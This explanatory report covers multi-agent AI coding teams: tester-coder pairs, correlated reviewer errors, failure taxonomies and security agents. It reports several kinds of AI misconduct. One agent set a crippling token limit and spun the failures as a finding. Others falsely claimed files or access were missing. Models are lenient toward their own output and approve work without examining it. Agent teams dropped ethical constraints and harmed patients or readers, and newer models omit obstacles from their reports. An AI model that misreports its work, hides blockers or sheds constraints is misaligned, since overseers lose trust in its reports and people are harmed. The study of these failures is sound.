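Hamdi and colleagues designed their coder-tester pair with these failures in mind. Both agents received the specification, but they kept separate histories. The coder could run its program up to three times before it had to send a version to the tester. The tester could run a compiled copy but could not read the source code, so it had to base its tests on the specification and the program's behaviour.

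The tester kept its tests and reran all of them on each new version. It told the coder which tests had failed and what might be wrong, but did not share the tests themselves. This made it harder for the coder to write a program that merely passed them. Only the tester could submit the final version, and only when every test passed, so the coder could not make a last, untested change. The tester could still weaken its own tests by rewriting or removing them.

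In one run, Fable wrote a program that predicts how a rubber-like material deforms. The first version matched a known exact solution almost perfectly. Astra then tried other loads and shapes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. After Fable corrected one part of the calculation, four still failed. Astra added a test that moved the edges of the object by the same amount. The interior should have moved with them, but the program put an interior point in the wrong place. Fable traced this to an incorrect formula. The third version passed all 27 tests, and the researchers confirmed in an independent check that it was right.

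The researchers tried the models in both roles and ran each arrangement five times on each of the 17 tasks, for 85 runs per arrangement. The last column of the table shows the estimated chance that three attempts at the same task would all be correct, which matters to anyone who relies on a single answer.

| Arrangement | Correct programs | All three attempts correct |
|---|---|---|
| Astra alone, one response | 70 of 85 | 68.8% |
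| Fable alone, one response | 74 of 85 | 79.4% |
| Astra codes, Fable tests | 79 of 85 | 88.8% |
| Fable codes, Astra tests | 75 of 85 | 84.7% |

Both pairs were more consistent than either model alone. The pair with Astra as the coder produced nine more correct programs than Astra did alone, but the pair with Fable as the coder produced only one more than Fable did alone.

Fable had been the best programmer and Astra the best tester, but the results were better when Astra programmed and Fable tested. Writing tests in a single response may be a poor guide to how well a model investigates a program over many rounds. The difference could also be due to chance, because the two pairs differed by only four programs out of 85.

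A single agent that could run its own code might have made some of the same gains. Hamdi and colleagues did not test this with Fable or Astra, but when they let Claude Opus 5 run its own code without a separate tester, its chance of getting all three attempts right rose from 65.9% to 77.1%. They call the pairing exploratory and recommend comparing it with single agents that have the same computing budget.

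The testers approved 16 wrong programs out of 170, and each of those programs had passed every test in the tester's final set.

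## How much a second reviewer adds

Another reviewer might have caught some of the 16 wrong programs that Hamdi and colleagues' testers approved. The number would depend largely on whether it tended to miss the same mistakes as the agents before it. Mistakes that several agents tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors.

### The arithmetic of extra reviewers

Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of defects, so that 300 out of 1,000 escape. A second reviewer also misses 30%, and its misses have nothing to do with the first one's. It therefore misses 30% of those 300, which leaves 90. A third reviewer of the same kind leaves 27. The share that escapes all three is

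0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%.

Now suppose that 200 of the 1,000 defects are invisible to all three reviewers, perhaps because they all misread an ambiguous specification in the same way. Each reviewer still misses 300 overall, so it must miss 100 of the other 800, or 12.5%. If those remaining misses are independent, the share that escapes is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202, or about 20.2%.

| Reviewers | Defects that escape if all misses are independent | Defects that escape if 200 are invisible to everyone |
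|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 2 | 90 | 213 |
| 3 | 27 | 202 |

With the shared blind spot, the third reviewer catches only about 11 more defects. Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal the blind spot, because each one misses 30% of defects with or without it. To detect it, a team has to give all its reviewers the same known defects and count how many every reviewer misses.

Adding reviewers can also increase false alarms. Suppose each of three reviewers wrongly blocks 10% of good changes, and any one of them can stop a merge. The chance that all three approve a good change is 0.9³, or 72.9%, so together they block 27.1% of good changes. This again assumes that the reviewers make mistakes independently. If all three always objected to the same good changes, the figure would stay at 10%.

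Most changes are good, so extra reviewers can easily add more false alarms than catches. Suppose a team submits 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty. One reviewer catches 35 of the faulty changes and blocks 95 of the 950 good ones. Three reviewers with the shared blind spot catch 40 and, if their false alarms are independent, block 257 good ones. The two extra reviewers stop five more faulty changes and 162 more good ones, which might be acceptable for a login system but not for a help page.

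The team could instead require two of the three reviewers to agree before blocking a change. With independent reviewers, the share of good changes blocked falls to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. But a defect escapes whenever at least two reviewers miss it, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or 21.6%.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Engineers ran into this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority answer. The system should be very reliable if the versions fail independently.

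Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes their experiment, in which 27 programmers at two universities wrote the same missile-defence program without communicating. Each version had to pass 200 tests and was then run on a million random cases. The versions failed on the same cases significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson's team later traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in geometric calculations. Eckhardt and Lee's theoretical explanation is that all the programmers work from one specification, which is unclear in places, and people with similar training tend to misread it in similar ways.

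Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents and the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the main trial, two or more programs failed on 429 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently, we would expect this on about 115 cases.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a trio. If the programs had failed independently, the average trio would have failed on fewer than one case, since the chance of two of three programs failing together would then be about 3 × 0.000387².

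The average of 131 combines two very different outcomes. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. The rest failed on about 416 cases each, slightly more than the average single program. Voting seems to have helped a trio a great deal unless at least two of its members shared a fault, in which case it hardly helped at all.

### Shared mistakes between models

Using different models makes failures less correlated, but not independent. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%. The choice of model mattered much more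 than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

Those experiments concern programs that vote, whereas a reviewer judges a program it didn't write. They are still relevant, because a reviewer that would have made the same mistake is less likely to notice it. Kim, Garg and colleagues showed this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. When they used one model's answers to grade another's, the grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

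Some of that agreement comes from the questions, since certain wrong answers are more plausible than others. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A team that picks the two strongest models may therefore get less variety than it would expect from two different models.

The effect can make a vote less accurate than its best member. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting could not identify which one. In software, a good test can sometimes identify the correct solution.

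Claims of very high reliability often depend on assuming that agents make errors independently. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) calculate that five agents that are each wrong 5% of the time can reduce the error rate to 0.11% by voting. They work at Lyzr, a company that builds agents, and they justify the assumption of independence partly by giving each agent a different random seed. A different seed changes the wording of an answer and the steps that lead to it, but not what the model learned in training. If one task in a hundred misled all five agents, the error rate could not fall below 1%, about nine times the calculated figure.

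### When review makes the code worse

A reviewer that finds mistakes can still do harm if it introduces others. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, measured both effects on 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest tasks. They tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with each model working alone, reviewing its own drafts, and reviewing the other's drafts. All the problems were newer than the models' training data.

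The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run any code. It then had to write out the final program, either copying the draft unchanged or correcting it. The program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

| Writer | Reviewer | Tasks passed | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | 83 (71.6%) | – | – | $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 104 (89.7%) | 26 | 5 | $0.44 |
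| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 98 (84.5%) | 21 | 6 | $0.31 |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 106 (91.4%) | – | – | $0.23 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 96 (82.8%) | 3 | 13 | $0.38 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 106 (91.4%) | 3 | 3 | $0.39 |

Review by Opus fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's failing drafts and broke 5 passing ones, raising the number that passed from 83 to 104. Review by GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Opus's failing drafts and broke 13 passing ones, lowering the number that passed from 106 to 96.

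The quality of the drafts affects how hard that is. Let *a* be the share of drafts that already work, *f* the share of faulty drafts that the reviewer fixes, and *b* the share of working drafts that it breaks. Review raises the pass rate only if

(1 − *a*) × *f* > *a* × *b*.

Opus wrote 106 working programs and 10 faulty ones. For a reviewer to increase the number of working programs, the percentage of faulty drafts it fixed had to be more than 10.6 times the percentage of working drafts it broke. GPT-5.5 fixed 30% of the faulty drafts and broke 12% of the working ones, a ratio of 2.5, so its reviews reduced the number of working programs.

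A much better reviewer would also have added little to Opus's drafts. On GPT-5.5's drafts, Opus fixed 79% of the faulty programs and broke 6% of the working ones. A reviewer with those rates would have fixed about eight of Opus's drafts and broken about six, for a net gain of one or two tasks. As coding agents improve, a reviewer that rewrites code has to break a smaller share of working programs to stay useful.

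GPT-5.5's harmful effect as a reviewer is only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.046). Opus was also the stronger programmer, so the experiment cannot show whether it is especially good at review. One of the fixes only removed formatting that had stopped the scoring program from reading the answer. On these problems, Opus alone passed more tasks than GPT-5.5 with an Opus reviewer, at about half the cost.

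Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced both models. The table therefore doesn't show which company's current model reviews better, but the inequality applies to any pair.

### Comments instead of rewrites

Xiang and colleagues read a sample of the drafts that changed from failing to passing or from passing to failing. Helpful reviews tended to repair one small fault, while harmful ones often discarded a working approach. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a correct program that kept numbers in a sorted list with a new design that failed. They did not count how often this happened. In most coding teams, though, the reviewer writes comments and the coder decides what to change, which could lead to quite different results.

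A reviewer that could only comment would have had to explain what was wrong with the sorted list. The coder could then have disagreed, or tried the new design and run both versions on some examples. To break even on Opus's drafts, the coder would have had to accept all three useful suggestions and reject ten of the 13 harmful ones.

Comments are not always safer than direct edits, because the coder can reject good advice or, as Imbue found, damage working code while following it. A reviewer that cannot edit also depends on the same judgement that produced the fault. Xiang and colleagues did not test comments, but they suggest making the reviewer decide whether the draft needs any correction before it writes code, which would be easy to try.

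### Do models favour their own work?

Correlated errors are one reason to doubt a model's review of its own work. Another is that the model may be too lenient. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and models preferred their own output to better human work.

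*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from Epoch's previous round of tests in which GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. The agent then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

A model that prefers its own work is sometimes right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, ask whether strong models choose their own answers simply because those answers are better. That explanation can't account for Epoch's finding, because the human work was better. It also doesn't easily account for a hiring study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025). The researchers controlled for résumé quality and still found a bias of 68% to 88% towards a model's own versions over human-written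 ones.

When a model reviews code, the context seems to affect its verdict a lot. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate patches (small changes to a program). Models tended to rate a patch as more correct when it appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when the same patch was presented in a new conversation. The extra leniency was greatest for faulty patches, the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. Telling a model that it had written the patch did not have the same effect.

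Starting a new conversation removed most of the problem. A forum post about the research, also called *Self-Attribution Bias*, compares several models and finds little sign that, in a new context, they were more lenient towards their own code than towards other models' code. *The Quiet Bundling* describes a test with 25 short pieces of code that carried random labels such as "Claude", "Codex" or "a human programmer". Claude and Codex showed no meaningful preference for code with their own company's label.

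Epoch's result and these tests can both be right. Whether a patch works is a narrower question, with less room for taste, than whether a research plan or a chart is good. A content writer's agent may therefore need an outside reviewer more than a coder's does, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

### A fresh context or a different model

Yan argues that most of the benefit of a second reviewer comes from its fresh context. Two agents running the same model don't share a bias the way one person doing both jobs would, because agents have no ego to protect and their performance depends on what is in their context. However, Yan does not compare this setup with a reviewer running a different model.

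The tests of leniency support Yan, as does part of Song's (2026) *Cross-Context Review*. In that experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that it had produced, which contained 150 planted errors. A review in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the session that had produced the material. However, a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and the difference between that and the fresh session could be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence against repeating a review in the same session than for starting a fresh one.

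In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) gave the same material to models from other companies. GPT-5.4 scored up to 32.3%, which was not significantly better than Opus in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, scored 24.0% with the original request and 27.0% without it. As a single reviewer, a different model offered no clear advantage, and a weak one looked like a poor choice.

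One Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two Opus reviews found 64 (42.7%). But the GPT-5.4 review alone also found 64, so much of the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found nearly as many errors as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Of the 150 errors, the Opus review missed 94 and the GPT-5.4 review missed 86. If their misses had been independent, about 54 errors would have escaped both (0.627 × 0.573 × 150), but 65 did. The second company's model therefore caught some errors that the first missed, but fewer than it would have if the misses had been independent.

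The evidence on which errors a reviewer finds goes against Yan. Song compared pairs of reviews by dividing the number of findings they shared by the number that either one made. Two Opus reviews in separate fresh sessions overlapped by 52%, and an Opus review in a fresh session overlapped by 60% with one in the original session. Between Opus and the other companies' models, the overlap fell to between 37% and 46%. Switching models therefore changed the findings more than changing the context, which had little effect. Some of the difference between models could be due to how many problems each one reported.

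A different model also raises false alarms of its own. Song estimates that 9% of the false alarms from other companies' models came from gaps in the models' knowledge. Most of these were claims that a real tool or feature mentioned in the text did not exist.

The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figures. A program scored the reviews partly by matching Korean keywords, but 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the first run were in English, so the program may have scored them too low. Opus also planted the errors, which may differ from the mistakes that agents make in ordinary work.

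Fresh context and a different model address different problems, so a team can use both. A fresh session is a sensible default because it reduces leniency and costs little. A second model is worth adding if it is about as strong as the first and, when tested on the team's own past bugs, catches defects that the first misses.

The best choice of reviewer may also depend on the material. In Song's experiment, Opus in a fresh session scored highest on code, with 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4. On technical tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1% and Opus 24.5%. The experiment had only ten items of each kind, but if the pattern holds, the password-reset team would gain more from having another company's model check the help page than the code.

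## How checks between agents fail

Correlated errors can make a reviewer miss faults even in a change it has studied carefully. Many checks fail for simpler reasons, such as the reviewer approving the work without studying it or never having received the requirement that the work violates.

### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) produced MAST, the first large classification of such failures, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They read 150 traces, which are full records of what the agents in a team wrote and did, and listed 14 failure modes in three groups. They then used a language model to label 1,642 traces from seven agent frameworks, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, according to this list.

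Faults in system design made up 44.2% of the failures. In these cases, agents ignored part of the specification, repeated finished steps, or did not recognise when to stop. In one trace, the researchers asked ChatDev for a version of the word game Wordle with a new five-letter word every day, and its program picked from a short fixed list. When they asked again and ruled out a fixed list, ChatDev still used one.

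Another 32.3% of the failures arose between agents. In one case, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in to an account. The service required a phone number as the username, but the phone agent did not tell the supervisor, and the supervisor did not ask about the login details. The supervisor gave up after several more failed attempts.

The remaining 23.5% were failures of verification, in which agents stopped too early, skipped a check or got it wrong. ChatDev's agents approved a chess program after superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled. They did not test it against the rules of chess, and it had bugs that appeared only when the game ran.

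The verification share probably understates how often checks failed, because any fault in a finished program got past whatever checks the team had, even if its cause was labelled under another group.

Cemri and colleagues tried two remedies on ChatDev, using 32 programming tasks. ChatDev originally completed 25.0% of the tasks, and 34.4% after the researchers improved the agents' instructions. They then added a review loop that ended only when the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the team had dealt with every comment. This raised the figure to 40.6%, about two more tasks than with better instructions alone, but more than half of the programs were still wrong. The models behind the traces date from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generations, so the exact shares are a poor guide to current teams.

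### Claims that no agent checks

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied much newer systems. They found 20 failure modes in more than 2,500 recorded runs of agents in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, on models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent acted for a different person or company, rather than for a single owner, and had files that the others could not open. The password-reset team is similar in one respect, because least privilege leaves each of its agents with information that the others lack.

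No agent in any of the runs fetched a document again or repeated a query to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes redid a calculation, but they accepted statements about files and systems without checking them. One agent said it could not reach the web because its browser tool was off, although it could have fetched pages from the command line. When an agent wrongly reports that it has no access, the others tend to accept this and stop trying. Some claims were hard to check because each agent worked in its own container, but the agents could at least have asked for the evidence.

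Lead agents also falsely claimed that material was missing. In an antitrust case, one wrote that an expert's report and a spreadsheet of sales data were "not provided", when agents it had never contacted had both. Whether a lead agent asked for help depended mostly on whether its instructions named the agent that had the missing document. In larger teams, lead agents more often submitted the final work before the others had replied.

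Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that a group of agents is only as reliable as its least reliable member unless the software connecting them carries out the checks. In some successful runs, two agents compared their wording line by line before filing their separate copies of an agreement. This habit is promising, but it may not explain why those runs succeeded, since the agents may have been more careful in other ways too.

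Agents can also fail after a correction has reached them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates in which several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. The models were open-weight, from the small LLaMA-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B, and weaker than those in Shekkizhar and colleagues' study. Among 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer, 94.9% contained a failure to correct an error and 83.4% a faulty group decision, such as agreeing too early. A high rate of uncorrected errors is to be expected, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct something.

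The researchers compared failed debates with 500 that ended correctly. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of each group. But agents stuck to a wrong reading of the problem in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones, and they agreed too early in 71% of the failed debates and 20% of the successful ones. Many of these problems began in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers.

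Giving the agents a way to look up evidence reduced failures the most, from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required combining several facts. Assigning explicit roles had no detectable effect, and increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. The larger teams also more often overruled a minority that had the right answer.

### More effective but less ethical

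A team can also complete its task by breaking a rule that a single agent would have kept. Shen, Zhu and colleagues, from Anthropic and other institutions, tested this on 12 tasks with five models in *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026). Their main results come from Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025.

Ten of the tasks went to a simulated consultancy whose agents worked as managers, specialists and interns, and emailed each other. Each task came from a real case in which a US federal agency had taken action against an organisation, such as a bank that charged minority borrowers more. The most profitable answer to the client's request would harm people, though the request did not explicitly ask for anything illegal. For comparison, a single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and had to imagine the team's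 discussion before writing its proposal.

The other two tasks went to a software team. A project manager agent divided the job into tickets and assigned them to coding agents, which shared one codebase. When a coder finished a ticket, it asked another coder to approve the work or reject it with comments. The agents had no other way to communicate. For comparison, a single coding agent did the whole project, with extra rounds to allow for the larger job.

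One software task was to recommend news articles that would attract many views without spreading misinformation. The other was to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, while keeping costs down. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as a discharge. The researchers designed both tasks so that no program could fully meet both the business goal and the ethical one.

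Teams of Opus 4.1 agents scored higher than single agents on business and lower on ethics. In the consultancy, the differences averaged 0.55 for business and 0.48 for ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues' shorter account of the study, gives the scores for a task in which a bank wanted more profit from its loans. The single agent scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

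The single agent refused to target poor and minority borrowers and proposed a programme to improve customers' financial health. The team proposed finding postcodes where households earned less than $45,000 and selling loans there that customers would refinance every 18 months. Some of the team's agents had raised ethical concerns, but in the final proposal these became a plan for paperwork that would defend the bank against regulators.

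### Constraints that disappear

Shen and colleagues describe two main ways checks fail in the software team. The project manager can split the job into subtasks so narrow that none of them includes a constraint on the whole product, and coders can approve each other's work without examining it.

The news task shows how a constraint disappears. The instructions limited misinformation to 5% of the top 50 articles. In one run, an agent wrote a guide to the program that listed minimising misinformation among its goals. Another agent wrote the code that ranked the articles, which gave each one a priority of

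0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

and put the highest priorities first. An article with a misinformation score of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.9 would get a priority of 0.90, while one with a misinformation score of 0.1 and the same confidence would get 0.34. The program therefore promoted false articles, and 88% of its top 50 were misinformation. A single agent given the same task reduced an article's score when the risk of misinformation was high. Its list contained 20% misinformation, which was also over the limit but far better.

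The team's list attracted 4.1 million views, and the single agent's attracted 2.7 million. The team probably did not knowingly trade accuracy for views, because its formula does not refer to views. The researchers had given false articles higher view counts on average, so a formula that favoured false articles also tended to select articles with more views. The formula would make sense in a tool that sends doubtful articles to fact-checkers, and the coder may have had something like that in mind. Both agents' work was reasonable on some reading of the job, but no agent compared the guide with the code.

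A requirement that disappears between the specification and a ticket produces no warning, unlike a merge conflict. Shekkizhar and colleagues saw the same problem when agents delegated work to each other. Price ceilings, limits on contract renewals and approval requirements sometimes became looser or disappeared, and agents then took unauthorised actions.

Shen and colleagues sampled 90 versions of the consultancy, with 3 to 16 agents and different hierarchies and contact lists, and found that the structure had little effect on the balance between business and ethics. The agents' instructions mattered more. Teams scored lower on ethics when more of their agents had instructions to ignore it. In the software tasks, Opus 4.1 teams of two, four and eight agents all scored about 0.75 to 0.85 on ethics, compared with about 0.95 for a single agent.

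A builder could copy each overall constraint into every ticket with little effort, but the Wordle example suggests that agents may ignore even an explicit instruction. Testing the finished product is more reliable. The news team had articles with fact-checked labels, so a short program could have counted the false ones in its top 50 and blocked the release because they made up 88%. The software that enforced Heng's command limit worked in the same way.

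### Approval without examination

The news team had a review step that should have caught such faults. In one run, the coder responsible for the evaluation script received no instructions about misinformation and came up with a strategy that maximised it. Before building it, the coder asked the agent in charge of the ranking engine for approval. That agent had designed a more balanced method itself, so it could have noticed the contradiction, but it approved the plan without mentioning any conflict.

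Reviewers in the software team tended to run the existing tests and approve the ticket without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. The tests gave evidence that the code ran, but none covered the conflict. Shen and colleagues identified this pattern by reading transcripts and do not report how often it occurred, so the study cannot show how much of the ethics gap came from careless approval.

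A team may not notice that its reviewer has become a rubber stamp. Suppose that 5% of changes are faulty and that a careful reviewer approves 95% of the good ones and 30% of the faulty ones. About 1.6% of the changes it approves are faulty. A rubber-stamp reviewer approves 95% of both kinds, so 5% of the changes it approves are faulty, the same share as with no review. But the careful reviewer approves 92% of all changes and the rubber stamp 95%, a difference that few teams would notice in their records. People who approve too many requests can also start to rubber-stamp them.

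Giving reviewers work with known faults can reveal a blind spot that several of them share. It would also reveal a reviewer that approves work without properly checking it. For the news team, the faults should include code that passes the tests but breaks a constraint, since a reviewer that only runs the tests will approve it. The team could also require the reviewer to write down each constraint and the evidence that the change respects it. An empty entry would then block the merge.

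Shen and colleagues report no experiment that added an independent reviewer to the team, so their study does not show how much of the gap a better review step would close. They leave monitoring agents and organisation-wide constraints to future work. The closest measurement comes from Cemri and colleagues, who added a review loop to ChatDev. The loop made more programs work, but they did not test ethics.

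### How far the ethics result extends

Refusals explain only part of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams. A single agent that refuses a request gets a high ethics score and a low business score, and single agents refused more often than teams did. For Opus 4.1 in the consultancy, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on a seven-point ethics scale. When the researchers left out every refusal and compared only full proposals, the gap was still 2.27 points, so refusals account for about 22% of it.

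Language models graded the consultancy's proposals, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the single agents an average of 0.72 for ethics and the teams 0.38. This gap was large, though smaller than the one between the models' averages of 0.85 and 0.42. The raters were members of the public, and only one person rated each proposal. The software tasks did not need graders, because the researchers could count false articles and missed cases of sepsis.

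The choice of model made a bigger difference than the team's structure. With Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, teams and single agents scored nearly the same in two of the three settings. The table shows the average team's score minus the average single agent's, with scores on scales from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
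|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | −0.142 | No significant change | No significant change |

On the news task, single agents running Opus 4.5 scored 0.213 higher on ethics than those running Opus 4.1. Teams improved by a similar amount, so the gap between teams and single agents remained. The researchers suspect that Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 extra safety training for work as an agent, especially with email, which the consultancy's agents used and the software team's did not. Such training would explain the consultancy result but not the improvement on sepsis.

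A small average gap can also hide rare failures. In two of the consultancy's tasks, one about an election and one about a car factory, some teams of Opus 4.5 agents produced proposals with very low ethics scores. Those cases matter to a company that runs thousands of jobs, even if the average looks safe.

The other three models worked only in the consultancy. Claude Sonnet 4 also showed a large ethics gap, although its teams and single agents had similar business scores, according to the paper's appendix. OpenAI's models did not show the pattern consistently. With GPT-4.1, single agents and teams both scored low on ethics, which left little room for a gap. With GPT-5-mini, single agents often did better on business because the teams could barely work together, with agents failing to send emails or writing them in the wrong format. For these reasons, the results do not show that teams of GPT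 models are safer.

The study gives good evidence that a team can behave worse than its members would alone. It cannot show how often current teams do so in ordinary work, because all five models are more than a year old and the researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict. A company can test its own team by giving the same tasks to the team and to a single agent, then comparing which rules each breaks.

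### Obstacles that go unreported

Diffusion of responsibility is psychologists' term for people's tendency to do less about a problem when others could act. A team of agents can show the same pattern even if no agent feels less responsible. In the consultancy, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections kept working while others raised objections. When some agents refused to take part, the rest stopped emailing them and passed the work among themselves. The agent that wrote the final proposal then heard mostly from those who had continued, so it was less likely to refuse.

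Agents that saw an ethical problem often added a caveat to a harmful plan instead of rejecting it. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to training that makes models helpful, since agents tend to accommodate requests from other agents. The effect also appeared in the sepsis task when the researchers explicitly allowed agents to ignore ethics. Single agents consistently refused to write a policy that would send patients home in life-threatening conditions, while teams were more willing to do so to save money.

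One possible remedy is to give a named agent the power to stop the work, as the password-reset team does with its security reviewer. Shen and colleagues did not test this. A veto would not be enough if the agent holding it received only a summary with the problem removed.

Newer models still leave problems out of their reports. In two tests described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. But they scored about the same on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI also found that adding instructions to Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

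An omission of this kind does more damage in a team, because other agents act on the report. Suppose the tester on the password-reset team cannot open the file that contains the thirty-minute limit. It tests everything else and truthfully reports that all its tests passed. The release agent treats the report as approval of the whole feature, and the content writer tells customers that links expire after thirty minutes. Only the tester has evidence that nobody checked the limit, and the other two agents have no reason to ask about it.

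The finished work may not reveal the problem either. If the links happen to expire on time, the release succeeds and the team learns nothing about its tester. Shekkizhar and colleagues therefore judged each run by the system's logs, the correctness of the final work, and how each agent had behaved towards the others. They found that individual agents could behave poorly even when the result was good. They also point out that an outsider would have to read the logs to tell an honest mistake about a missing document from a deliberate lie.

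The software around the agents can make part of that comparison automatically. It already records every command that fails and every file an agent cannot open. Before accepting a handoff, it could list those events and require the agent to explain each one. In the example, the tester would have to explain the file it had failed to open before it could report a pass. This would not catch a check that the tester never attempted, so the handoff would also need to list each requirement in the specification with the test that covers it.

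## Security agents and hostile input

An attacker can exploit a team's accidental weaknesses, such as requirements lost between tickets and claims that no agent checks. A security agent tries to find the resulting flaws first. But the team also reads text from strangers, which an attacker can use to influence the agents themselves.

### What a security agent looks for

A general reviewer mainly checks that a change does what the specification asks, while a security agent checks what else a hostile user could make it do. The security agent often starts by tracing untrusted data, meaning anything a stranger can control. In the password reset, that includes the email address in the form and the secret code in the link. The agent follows each one through the program to the places where it could do damage, such as a database query or the text of an outgoing email.

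It also checks the access rules. A valid link should change only one account's password, and the server has to enforce this even if someone alters the request after the page has loaded. Finally, the agent examines dependencies, the outside code packages the site relies on. A package may have a known flaw, or a stranger may have published it under a name similar to that of a trusted package.

Some of the flaws these checks flag will be false alarms. To confirm a suspected flaw, the agent tries the attack on the team's isolated test copy of the site and, if it works, sends the coder the steps. Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* describes a product that builds the customer's code and tries to exploit each suspected flaw, which reduces false alarms. A failed attempt is less conclusive than a successful one, because the agent may not have found the right steps.

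An agent that can write working attacks needs supervision too. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which runs Australia's national cyber security centre, suggests that organisations using agents for defence monitor them live, keep logs and have a way to halt them.

### Teams that find, dispute and prove flaws

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised agents that run on several models. Auditor agents read the code and report possible flaws with evidence. Debater agents argue for and against each one, asking whether an attacker could reach and exploit the faulty code. After the system merges duplicates, prover agents try to build an input that triggers the flaw.

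By May 2026 Microsoft had fixed 16 Windows vulnerabilities that its engineers found with MDASH, four of them critical. One was in a service that sets up secure network connections. The service copied a record without copying the memory that the record pointed to. It then released that memory twice, once for each copy, so a stranger could take control of the service by sending two packets. The fault involved six files, and a reviewer that read one file at a time would have missed it. The best clue was another place in the same code where programmers had handled the copy correctly.

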